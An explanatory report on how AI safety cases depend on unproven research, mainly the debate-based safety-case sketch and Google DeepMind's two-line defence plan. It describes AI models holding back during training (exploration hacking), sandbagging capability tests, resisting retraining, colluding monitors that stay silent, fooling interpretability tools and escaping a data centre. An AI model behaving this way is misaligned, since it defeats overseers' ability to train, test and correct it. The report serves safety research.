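# How AI safety arguments combine when one plan depends on another plan's unproven parts

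## What a safety argument is, and how one comes to depend on another

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for decades for systems such as nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and researchers have been drafting them for advanced AI since 2024. Many of the AI drafts hold only if other research, often unfinished, succeeds.

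*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan of this kind, which uses debate to train an honest AI research assistant. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides which was right, and the verdict sets each system's reward in training. If the rules of the debate favour honesty, enough training should produce honest answers. But a model might hold back certain strong arguments. Training cannot reinforce arguments the model never tries, so its scores can level off before it has become honest. Researchers call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, the plan needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not avoiding strategies that would earn high reward. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get one, which they call "a major gap".

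They leave this gap for other researchers to address. Their employer, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists exploration hacking as a research problem separate from debate. UK AISI's alignment team wrote in its research agenda that it was far from being able to build safety cases of this type, partly because of exploration hacking. In April 2026, Jang, Falck and colleagues concluded in *Exploration Hacking* that sufficiently capable models might hold back in training, and that this could undermine safety cases built on debate.

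So the debate plan contains a borrowed guarantee, which is a claim that one argument depends on but that another argument, team or research programme is supposed to establish.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement in the safety case that other claims, or evidence, must support. Evidence is the material at the bottom: test results, proofs, calculations, expert surveys. Context fixes what the claims are about, for example which system and which setting. An assumption is a statement that the argument uses without supporting it. A very small safety case for the research assistant might read:

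- Claim: the assistant is acceptably safe to use in this data centre.
- Supporting claim: it gives false answers too rarely to do serious harm.
- Evidence: the error rate that inspectors found in a sample of its answers.
- Context: the data centre has no outside connection, and staff reset it after every job.
- Assumption: the assistant did not hold back during training.

Someone who doubts the main claim can now say which part of the argument they doubt. The sample may be too small. Someone may be about to connect the data centre to the internet, and the argument would then no longer apply. If the assistant did hold back, its good record on the sample is a poor guide to how it will behave next month.

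Real safety cases can be very long, so engineers usually draw them as diagrams, commonly in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British organisation, maintains its standard, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, claims go in rectangles, references to evidence in circles, and assumptions in ovals marked with an A. A hollow diamond under a claim means that the argument for it has not yet been developed. Claims-arguments-evidence notation, which Buhl and colleagues use, has a separate shape for the reasoning step, so an author has to explain why the evidence is enough for the claim. Their diagrams also have red ovals for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference might be wrong.

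Both notations are designed to help a reviewer find the weak step in an argument, but they don't make the argument stronger. SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth.

### Support, context and backup

One argument can rest on another in three ways, and it matters a good deal which of them is in play.

One safety argument can depend on another by using the other's conclusion as a premise. For example, the debate plan's claim that the model has learned to play the debate game well follows only if the model did not hold back, and the plan relies on exploration research to support that premise.

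A safety argument can also take another argument's conclusion as background context. Buhl and colleagues want to show that a few mistakes by their assistant could do only limited damage, and they say they are assuming sufficient security in the computing environment. Somebody else, presumably a security team, has to show that the environment is secure, and the debate argument applies only if it is.

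A safety argument can also have another argument as a backup, which separately supports the same conclusion. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the debate argument with evidence from a model's behaviour, such as tests that offer it fake opportunities to misbehave, or with evidence from its internal workings.

An argument needs all of its supporting claims and all of its context to hold. If a conclusion rests on both P and Q, and Q fails, the argument no longer gives a reason to believe the conclusion, however good the case for P, though the conclusion might still be true. The GSN standard reflects this by treating the links from several supporting claims to the claim above them as one indivisible inference.

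An argument can also fail because its context is false. If an author states a claim under the assumption that the data centre is secure, the claim doesn't cover insecure data centres. Poor security would therefore make the argument useless without refuting any premise inside it. This kind of dependence is easier to miss than support. Under the GSN rules, a context or assumption applies to the entire argument beneath the point where the author attaches it, and the author need not repeat it lower down. One false background statement near the top can therefore make dozens of claims useless, even if none of them mention it.

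A backup argument changes the logic from "and" to "or". If the debate argument fails but a separate argument from interpretability holds, the conclusion still holds. This works only if the backup is sufficient alone and the flaw in the main argument doesn't also defeat the backup. Buhl and colleagues hope for something looser. They think several independent arguments, each with flaws, might together make a decent safety case by accumulating evidence, even if none could establish the conclusion alone.

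Under the GSN standard, two lines of argument drawn beneath a single claim are both required, even though they look like alternatives. GSN has a symbol for choice, which can show that a claim needs, say, any one of three supporting claims. But the symbol is meant for reusable templates, and authors normally have to settle the choice before they deliver the finished argument. An author who draws debate and interpretability side by side, meaning that either is enough, has therefore formally declared that the system needs both. It is safer to write "either of these is enough" in words and then defend that claim.

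The all-must-hold pattern also applies to whole research programmes. UK AISI hopes to fund alignment research that produces methods which "in combination" deal with three problems, and the combined argument would be unfinished if any one of them remained unsolved. The first is scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge. The second is interpretability good enough to rule out the worst cases, in which errors that look random combine to defeat what people intended. The third is exploration, which the debate plan left open.

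### Four grades of assumption

An argument by definition gives no support for its own assumptions. An assumption may have strong support elsewhere or none, and a reader who wants to know how far to rely on a plan has to find out which. The debate literature includes assumptions with every level of support.

Some assumptions rest on a proof, but a proof is conclusive only for the exact statement proved, and plans often need a slightly different one. For example, theorists have shown that in a version of debate with cross-examination, debaters with perfect play and unlimited computing power can lead a judge with modest computing power to the right answer on any problem in a class called NEXP, where even checking a solution can take exponentially long. Nobody can build such debaters, and Buhl and colleagues accept that it remains unclear whether debate would succeed with realistic computing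 limits.

Other assumptions have passed tests but have not been proven. Buhl and colleagues cite experiments in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges could not. As of May 2025, experiments where that gap was small or absent had not shown this benefit. Test results typically support an assumption only under the conditions tested, and the plan may have to work under other conditions.

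An untested assumption is one that somebody has written down but nobody has checked. The debate plan needs stability, which means roughly that small changes in the probabilities fed into a debate do not flip its outcome. Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this, so they left the evidence box in their diagram blank. They also left the box blank for their belief that exploration hacking is the main thing likely to stop training from reaching the right result, a belief they describe as mostly a hunch. They deserve credit for the blank boxes, which show readers exactly which claims lack evidence. UK AISI concedes that its researchers may never prove stability for their methods and asks for experiments instead, which could turn an untested assumption into a tested one.

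The worst assumptions are the ones nobody has written down. A common one is that the author has thought of everything. If an engineer argues that a machine is safe because each hazard on a list has been dealt with, the argument assumes that the list is complete. SCSC uses this example to illustrate what an assumption is. Claims-arguments-evidence notation helps expose such assumptions. When an author breaks a claim into parts that do not strictly imply it, the author must add a side-claim saying why the parts are enough. Buhl and colleagues divide the harm their assistant could do into false research papers, malicious code and escape from the data centre, then add the side-claim that nothing relevant is missing. The argument depends on that claim whether or not it is stated, but stating it makes it easier for a reviewer to challenge.

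No notation can guarantee that every hidden assumption comes out, of course. An author who has not noticed an assumption cannot draw it.

### The alignment methods

The AI safety arguments that depend on one another mostly concern a few alignment methods, which are techniques for making AI systems do what their developers intend.

In learning from human feedback, the established method, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. This depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise models when people can't.

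In debate, developers have AI systems argue against each other and reward them according to a judge's verdict. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the new model as the helper. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels, hoping the model learns the task the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes.

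Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Its purpose in a safety argument is to provide evidence beyond the model's outputs, which a deceptive model could manipulate.

### From nuclear plants to AI companies

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Fields as different as healthcare and high-rise building now use it too. In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and UK AISI added them to its research agenda the same year.

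Feakins and colleagues, who write from within the older safety engineering tradition, think that the AI researchers have borrowed the name more than the practice. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one part of the evidence. AI safety cases have tended to arrive at the end, and to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. They also point out that the main reason given for using safety cases in AI is their record in other industries, and that this reason lapses if the methods behind the record do not come along too. (That makes the case for AI safety cases itself an argument with a borrowed premise.)

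The criticism seems right about safety cases that rest on testing a finished model. It is weaker against the debate plan, whose central claims are about how developers train the system. But developers then need to know what happened during training, which is why the plan needs an exploration guarantee.

Among AI companies, Google DeepMind has made the plainest commitment to safety cases. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would develop a safety case for models with certain dangerous capabilities and make them generally available only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case before external deployment of any model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. For thresholds concerning automated AI research,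 the requirement also covers high-risk use inside the company. These safety cases are narrower than an engineer's because they address only the severe risks tied to these capability levels.

Anthropic has moved away from its earlier firm requirement for an "affirmative case" about the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and rewrote the policy two weeks later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, promises a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the company's reasoning about each threat and the overall level of risk. It also recommends that all developers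 make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but says that Anthropic cannot unconditionally commit to doing this alone. Anthropic does promise to require such an argument of itself if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

OpenAI's documents resemble safety cases but aren't called that. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) led to two kinds of report, both of which inform the decision to deploy a model. One sets out the model's safeguards and assesses how well they work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

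Many more companies have published some sort of safety policy, which sets out how the company means to keep risk acceptable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve developers with one. That list predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. A company can have a safety policy without promising a structured argument that a particular model is safe.

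## Finding the unproven parts a plan relies on: a worked example

We can find the unproven parts a plan relies on by writing down its top claim and asking what would have to be true for that claim to hold. We then ask the same about each answer until every branch ends in either existing evidence or a gap. Beside each gap, we write which research programme should fill it, or "nobody" if there isn't one.

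UK AISI has deliberately used safety cases this way. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk he gave shortly before the debate sketch came out, Pfau (2025) described splitting a safety claim into sub-problems clear enough for many researchers to attempt in parallel, then funding as many attempts as possible. The debate sketch, which Pfau co-wrote, is a good one to practise on because it was written to expose the gaps.

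### The setting and the four claims

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that runs two copies of one model to speed up its own research. One copy, the oracle, discusses research ideas and experimental designs with staff. It can't run code, and the company logs and monitors its conversations. The other copy is an agent inside a data centre with no external connection. Staff send it a question, and it can use the machines in any way for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the data centre. Staff ask the agent only about AI research, and don't ask it for value judgements.

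The sketch includes a detailed argument only about the agent. The oracle would need a similar argument, and somebody would also have to show that the two copies don't make each other more dangerous, for example by covertly coordinating. These two gaps come before the main argument and appear as grey boxes at the top of the diagram, where a reader could easily skip them.

The worry about the agent is that it might sabotage the research, say by faking results. The top claim is that it is honest enough not to cause unacceptable outcomes, where "honest" simply means giving correct answers. Four claims support this, and all of them must hold:

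1. Training reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy in any way.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate doesn't drift past a slightly higher limit once the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

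(Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, and say that a real safety case should use probabilities.)

In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI listed the ingredients as debate, exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input, followed by online training in a low-stakes context. Splitting the four claims reveals several more ingredients.

### Training has to find the honest strategy

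The claim about training has three parts. Good strategies must exist for debaters with realistic computing power, training must have converged, and it must have converged to the global equilibrium rather than a worse one.

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require, would have to prove that the strategies exist. Developers can check for themselves that training has settled by watching the scores level off and looking over some outputs, but it's much harder to show that training settled in the right place.

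One reason it might not is that the training method is too weak to find anything better. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence against this, which is that computers can efficiently solve games of a similar form if every strategy fits in a table, though debate strategies don't. A model may also get an answer right through learned pattern recognition but might need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it to a judge.

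Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that theorists had mostly skipped this problem. Earlier work typically analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides. In the paper's model, the debaters start out not knowing the judge's standards and learn from the verdicts. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These cases don't show that debate training usually fails, but they do show that a game can have an honest equilibrium that its players can't learn to reach.

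The other reason is exploration hacking. Box E5.2, for Buhl and colleagues' hunch that this is the main remaining danger, is blank, as is E5.5, the box for stability. Box E5.3 is filled in, but the evidence listed there is exploration guarantees, which nobody has. A reader who only counted blank boxes would miss what may be the largest gap in the argument, so it's worth checking whether the evidence listed in each box exists yet.

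Buhl and colleagues suggest several places an exploration guarantee might come from:

- Interpretability researchers might be able to explain why training levelled off, and so tell a model that has run out of better strategies from one that is avoiding them.
- Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, might reveal from a model's weights whether some extra training data would have an outsized effect on its reward. That would suggest the model had been holding back.
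- Researchers could build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that others can study them, and test which training methods force them to explore.
- Developers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back.

Of these, model organisms have seen the clearest progress. Jang and colleagues count a model as exploration hacking only if it can perform the target behaviour but almost never tries it in training. They trained models to underperform on chosen tasks, and some then resisted further training meant to restore their performance, while still learning normally on other tasks. Monitoring detected them, and training on examples of good answers quickly undid the effect. Current frontier models didn't hold back without being trained to, though some reasoned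 about doing so when given enough information about their training.

This is useful but far from a guarantee. The models reasoned openly about underperforming, which made them easier to catch. The fix needs examples of good answers, but the debate plan is meant for questions where people struggle to recognise them. Jang and colleagues also distinguish between training that draws out dangerous abilities, draws out useful ones, or instils desired behaviour. They tested the first two, whereas debate training is mainly the third.

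### Winning has to mean being right

Debate is needed because nobody can check the system's answers directly. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary process that expands every argument and counterargument into a tree and asks a judge to rule on every branch. That process would take far too much work to run. A real debate follows only one path through the tree, much as a single game of Go between strong players follows one line of play but still gives some evidence about which moves were best.

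The second claim therefore needs debate to give nearly the same answers as the exhaustive process, and the exhaustive process to be mostly right.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the match between the two. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Geoffrey Irving, who also co-wrote the sketch, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that researchers at OpenAI ran into the problem in experiments with people. The participants debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. One winning strategy was to give a long, complicated, false argument. The honest debater could say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the liar would reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

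*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example, using a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but doesn't know which, so any interval the opponent challenges probably contains no factor.

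The sketch relied on a protocol, then unpublished, that was supposed to prevent this. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim. He doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks one subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She profits only if she is right about the direction, and she profits more if his error is larger.
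4. They repeat this on smaller and smaller subclaims until a human judge settles the last one.

Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 1% chance of being false. Almost any subclaim Alice picks will be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by one percentage point and Alice will earn almost nothing. She no longer gains from hiding the flaw where neither of them can find it.

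The paper came out in June 2025, a month after the sketch. It offered a proof that, on average over the questions asked, an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice using computing effort comparable to hers. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version contains the corrected theorem. Since a proof can also fail as support, anyone who relies on one should record which version they are using.

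Even the corrected proof shows only that a good Bob exists, not that training will find him. It constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because each step requires the true answers. Much of the argument therefore still depends on the claim about training.

### Stability

Irving, who co-wrote the paper, also told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem". His statement is compatible with the paper because the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, but under it an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable.

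Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose that two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, then even if the errors cluster in the worst possible way, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, which is a multiplier of 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, an error in any one of those 50 overturns the majority, and the multiplier is 50. The claim about the prime number has the same weakness, since a factor in any one interval refutes it.

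*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to continue with. If the argument isn't too sensitive, he can compute a way to pick subclaims at random that gives him a decent chance of landing on a false one. With a multiplier of 4 and three rounds, he catches a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. If Alice makes 99 subclaims each time, checking everything would mean looking at 970,299 subclaims.

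This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways that matter for the safety case. First, the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues had thought an average-case analysis was probably necessary. Second, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more tractable.

However, the new protocol still needs stability, and there is now reason to think this will be hard to avoid. Buhl and colleagues had hoped that a later protocol might not need it. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs while treating human judgement as a black box, which means consulting it without using any other information about it. All the earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement this way. Progress would therefore require assumptions about how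 people judge, which would be new borrowed guarantees.

None of this fills box E5.5. The theorems show what follows if arguments are stable, but someone still has to find out whether the arguments in real AI research are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues speculate that arguments in empirical science are often stable and that mathematical proofs often aren't, in which case debaters could use proof-checking software for the mathematics. This division of labour seems plausible to me only where the empirical and mathematical claims can be cleanly separated, and in machine learning papers they often can't be.

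### People have to judge well

Even the exhaustive process depends on the people who judge its final subclaims. Buhl and colleagues need those people to judge without much systematic error, and they need the model that stands in for them during training to imitate them faithfully. That imitation depends partly on the same safeguards that the judge model helps to support. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest trial debates as evidence, including debates in mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with the truth.

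The sketch assumes that random judging errors will cancel out over training, so that only systematic errors matter. According to the sketch, nobody knows how much systematic error is tolerable. Lechner and colleagues' results suggest that the amount could be uncomfortably small. In ordinary online learning, a learner that gets wrong feedback 1% of the time can bring its own error rate down towards 1%. For debate, they can construct problems where the learner's mistakes must grow in proportion to any chosen multiple of the judge's. Their proof allows the judge's errors to fall in the worst possible places, so random errors may still cancel out.

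Two further problems would remain even with perfect judges. Some truths are hard to defend by explicit argument, and a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running may be one of them. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks fine but the overall claim is false. Protocols with cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

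Experiments can't yet settle much of this. Irving said in the same interview that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines after a couple of turns. People can keep a debate going for hours, and he expects superintelligent models to be able to debate for at least that long.

### How the gaps interact

An exploration guarantee is of little use if the reward is wrong. If judges prefer a persuasive false paper to a true one, a model that explores thoroughly will find the persuasive false paper. The work on exploration is therefore useful only if the work on protocols and human judgement also succeeds.

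An unstable argument is less dangerous than the diagram suggests, though the diagram shows stability as one of several supports that the second claim needs. When an argument isn't stable, prover-estimator debate returns no answer, so the company loses a useful result without receiving a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that developers could notice the problem, because Alice's average score would fall below a known threshold. Exploration hacking is much harder to notice, since a model that is holding back can look just like one that has finished learning.

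It therefore helps to also write beside each gap what happens if nobody fills it and whether anyone would notice. A gap that only makes an assistant less useful can still lead to a safety problem if a company gets tired of an assistant that rarely answers and switches to a less careful method.

### Keeping errors rare, and making them affordable

The third claim, that the error rate won't drift, rests on online training, where the company keeps training the agent while using it. The company uses debate to assess every action the agent takes, and retrains the agent at regular intervals. A separately trained checker also debates each finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The company has to set all this up correctly. The third claim also depends on the second, because retraining on a bad reward would make the agent worse.

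The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, an idea that Buhl and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision could cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before the company retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. The delay before retraining matters because a system that has gone wrong can keep making harmful decisions until it is retrained.

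Suppose the worst decision would cost £1,000, the company retrains after every 10 decisions, and it has £100 million at stake. Then ρk is £10,000, which is small compared with the amount at stake. If the training reward is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a fully aligned system, grows no faster than ρk√T. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is £1 million after 10,000 decisions and £10 million after a million, so the bound on the average loss falls from £100 to £10 per decision and keeps falling as T grows.

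With an imperfect reward, some fraction of decisions, ε′, will continue to be wrong, adding a loss of up to ρε′T. If ε′ is 1%, the extra loss is up to £10 per decision and doesn't shrink over time. After ten million decisions, it could reach the full £100 million. A low-stakes setting allows time for correction, but the error rate still has to be low.

For research sabotage, Buhl and colleagues count bad actions instead of pounds. They assume that every bad action is as harmful as possible, then ask whether the agent could take enough of them in one run to do serious damage. Suppose that a run involves 2,000 actions, one in a thousand is bad, and effective sabotage takes 20 bad actions. An average run has only two, but ten runs have 20 between them, so the argument fails if the agent can carry a plan from one run to the next. To prevent this, staff reset the data centre, and the plan needs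 security engineers to show that the agent can't escape or interfere with the reset.

The sketch covers only sabotage and leaves malicious code and escape for similar arguments. It also assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman. That assumption may not hold for long, since Irving's most likely forecast in 2026 was superintelligence within two or three years. The third and fourth claims no longer hold in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors could be disastrous.

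### Who is working on the gaps now

UK AISI's alignment team went on to run the £30 million Alignment Project. In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from the team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, to found a nonprofit called Resolution. Anyone who wrote "UK AISI" beside a gap in 2025 should therefore check whether the people they had in mind are still there. In its launch post, Resolution gives the debate plan's training problem as an example of a gap in one field that other fields could fill. Learning theory and game theory could show which equilibria training will reach. Resolution also warns that all of its research bets could fail.

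The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Claim | Borrowed part | Expected source | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reached equilibrium | Good strategies exist for realistic debaters | Complexity theory | Proved for stable problems, after a correction |
| Training reached equilibrium | Training can find those strategies | Learning theory | Open; Lechner and colleagues found cases where opposed debaters can't learn |
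| Training reached equilibrium | Exploration hacking is the main remaining obstacle | No clear owner | A hunch; box E5.2 is blank |
| Training reached equilibrium | Exploration guarantees | Interpretability, learning theory, model organisms | Open; Jang and colleagues built model organisms and tested countermeasures |
| Equilibrium means few errors | A protocol that resists obfuscated arguments | Complexity theory | Achieved in theory for stable problems; Li and colleagues have the stronger guarantee |
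| Equilibrium means few errors | Stability | Complexity theory, experiments | Box E5.5 is blank; unclear which real research questions qualify |
| Equilibrium means few errors | Reliable human judgement | Trial debates, better protocols | Open; small judging errors can cause large learning errors |
| Error rate doesn't drift | Correct online training on a sound reward | The developer, and the second claim | Depends on the reward |
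| Setting tolerates the errors | A secure, low-stakes environment | Security engineering, threat modelling | Each developer must show it for its own system |

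## What the main alignment proposals take from one another

A whole research programme, like a single safety case, depends on certain conditions being true. Different programmes share many of these conditions, so one unsolved problem can delay several programmes.

### Eleven proposals that needed better tools

Hubinger (2020) judged each proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* partly on its outer and inner alignment. A proposal has outer alignment if people would be happy with a model that actually pursued its training objective. It has inner alignment if training produces a model that pursues that objective. Inner alignment fails, for example, if a model behaves well in training only to avoid correction and pursues something else afterwards.

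Most of the eleven proposals pair a training method, for outer alignment, with some way of inspecting the model, for inner alignment. Five of the training methods are versions of iterated amplification and one is debate. Two use reward modelling, in which one model learns from human feedback what people want and another learns to satisfy it. In the recursive version, already trained models help people give feedback on the next one.

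Six of the proposals use transparency tools (called interpretability tools in this report) to check the model for deception or other thinking it shouldn't be doing. The other five use relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and developers train the model to lower that estimate. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, but some inputs are impossible to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of an enormous number. Developers can't test this model because nobody can work out the factors. Relaxed adversarial training would instead create the internal activity the model would have if it believed it had seen them. That requires a good understanding of the model's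 internals, so these five proposals also depend on interpretability.

Two of the eleven proposals depend almost entirely on transparency tools. With microscope AI, developers train a model only to make predictions, then use the tools to read off what it has learned. People act on that knowledge themselves instead of building an AI agent. With STEM AI, developers train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics, and use the tools to confirm that it isn't reasoning about anything else. A model that has learned little about people should be worse at deceiving them, but it also can't help with alignment research, which involves reasoning about people. Hubinger worried that STEM AI could speed up dangerous technology and leave somebody else to align the systems that followed.

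The tools weren't ready in 2020, when Hubinger thought that a person inspecting a finished model was unlikely to catch deception the model was actively hiding. Shah and colleagues reviewed the progress made by April 2025. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect lies with at least 95% accuracy in conversations where the model had an incentive to lie. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and challenged teams of auditors to find it. Several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed.

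This is still well short of what the eleven proposals need. Shah and colleagues compared seven kinds of interpretability technique and rated their confidence in the conclusions as low for five and medium for two. They thought a safety case based on interpretability would need high confidence, and that the field was very far from it. In December 2026, the debate plan still lacked the exploration guarantee it needs, whether from interpretability or anywhere else.

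Even with better tools, developers would have to choose when to use them. If they inspect a model only after training, it may already have learned to evade inspection, but if they train it to pass inspection, it may learn to pass without becoming any safer. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to use different techniques for training a model and for checking the result.

This advice makes it harder to combine proposals. In Hubinger's version of debate, each debater can win by using transparency tools to expose bad intentions in the other. A model trained this way has a strong incentive to learn to fool those tools, so if they later find no bad intentions in it, that is weak evidence that it is honest. A developer who wants both this kind of debate and a final interpretability check needs two sets of tools, and some reason to think that a model that has learned to fool one set won't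 also fool the other.

### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

The plan that Shah and colleagues set out for Google DeepMind has two lines of defence against misaligned models. One is to train the model well. Developers judge its outputs using amplified oversight (another name for scalable oversight), then train it on those judgements and look for unusual situations in which it needs more training. The company planned to concentrate on debate for oversight.

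The other line of defence, called AI control, is for when training has failed. The company treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, limiting what the model can access, keeping logs, and using other AI systems to monitor it.

The plan's summary states four background assumptions:

- Nothing fundamental will stop AI at the human level.
- Very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.
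- AI could plausibly speed up AI research, and so its own progress.
- Progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that general capabilities won't leap ahead when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The four assumptions carry very different risks if they are wrong. If AI stalls at the human level, arrives late or never speeds up its own development, the company will mostly have prepared for a harder problem than it faces. If progress is discontinuous, the company could have a model far more capable than its safeguards were built to handle. Continuity is the only one of the four that makes the plan's task easier, so it most needs support.

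In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic considered this assumption reasonable, but not likely enough to use in a safety case. When GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came up as examples of jumps, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replied that the plan was meant to handle larger jumps than those. A new release can look like a leap to users even if its developers saw steady progress. The same person added that continuous progress can still be very fast, and that the authors could be wrong.

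### Where one line relies on the other

AI control is supposed to work when training has failed, so it shouldn't depend on training having succeeded. In the Google DeepMind plan, control relies on successful training in two places.

The choice of monitor can make one proposal depend on another. People can't check every action a powerful model takes, so cheaper AI judges have to do most of the checking. The previous generation of model is an obvious candidate because the company has already trained it to be aligned. But if training can fail on the new model, it may also have failed on the old one, and a misaligned judge might collude with the new model by not reporting its bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that using the previous model works to the extent that the company is relying on its first line of defence, which is alignment training, but doesn't straightforwardly work for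 the second, which is meant to limit harm if that training fails.

People can usually recognise unsafe outputs from current systems, but monitors may also need amplified oversight, such as debate, to judge the hardest outputs from future systems. If debate has a weakness that lets a false argument win in training, the same weakness could let a false argument past the monitors.

Shah and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with collusion, one of which is to plant fake misbehaviour and see whether the judge reports it. Collusion works only if the judge stays silent almost every time, so this test should reveal it. If the judge reports half of all attempts at random, a model that makes five attempts has about a 3% chance of getting away with all of them. The test requires that the judge can't tell planted misbehaviour from the real thing.

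Another option is to use a judge that is too weak to collude. The company would test the judge's abilities to establish this, but the judge could deliberately do badly on the tests. Shah and colleagues note that exploration hacking makes this easy if testers use reinforcement learning to draw out hidden abilities. So the debate plan's exploration problem recurs here, even though nobody is training the judge by debate.

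### Eight conditions, and how many of them can sink the plan

The two lines of defence are an example of what Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, wants to see more of. He considers Google's plan the best from any leading AI company that he knows of, but thinks that most of it is "depth-first", a series of steps that each depend on something being true. He lists eight such conditions:

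1. AI capabilities improve at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
3. Google, or somebody else, can tell what level of capability is dangerous.
4. Tests can bring out a model's dangerous capabilities if it has them.
5. Google can align the AI that it uses to help with alignment, or misalignment is easy enough to spot, or that AI doesn't need to be aligned.
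6. Google will spend enough of its computing power on alignment research when other uses are more profitable.
7. An AI that is useful enough to solve alignment isn't itself an existential threat.
8. An AI that is strong but not superintelligent can, in principle, solve alignment.

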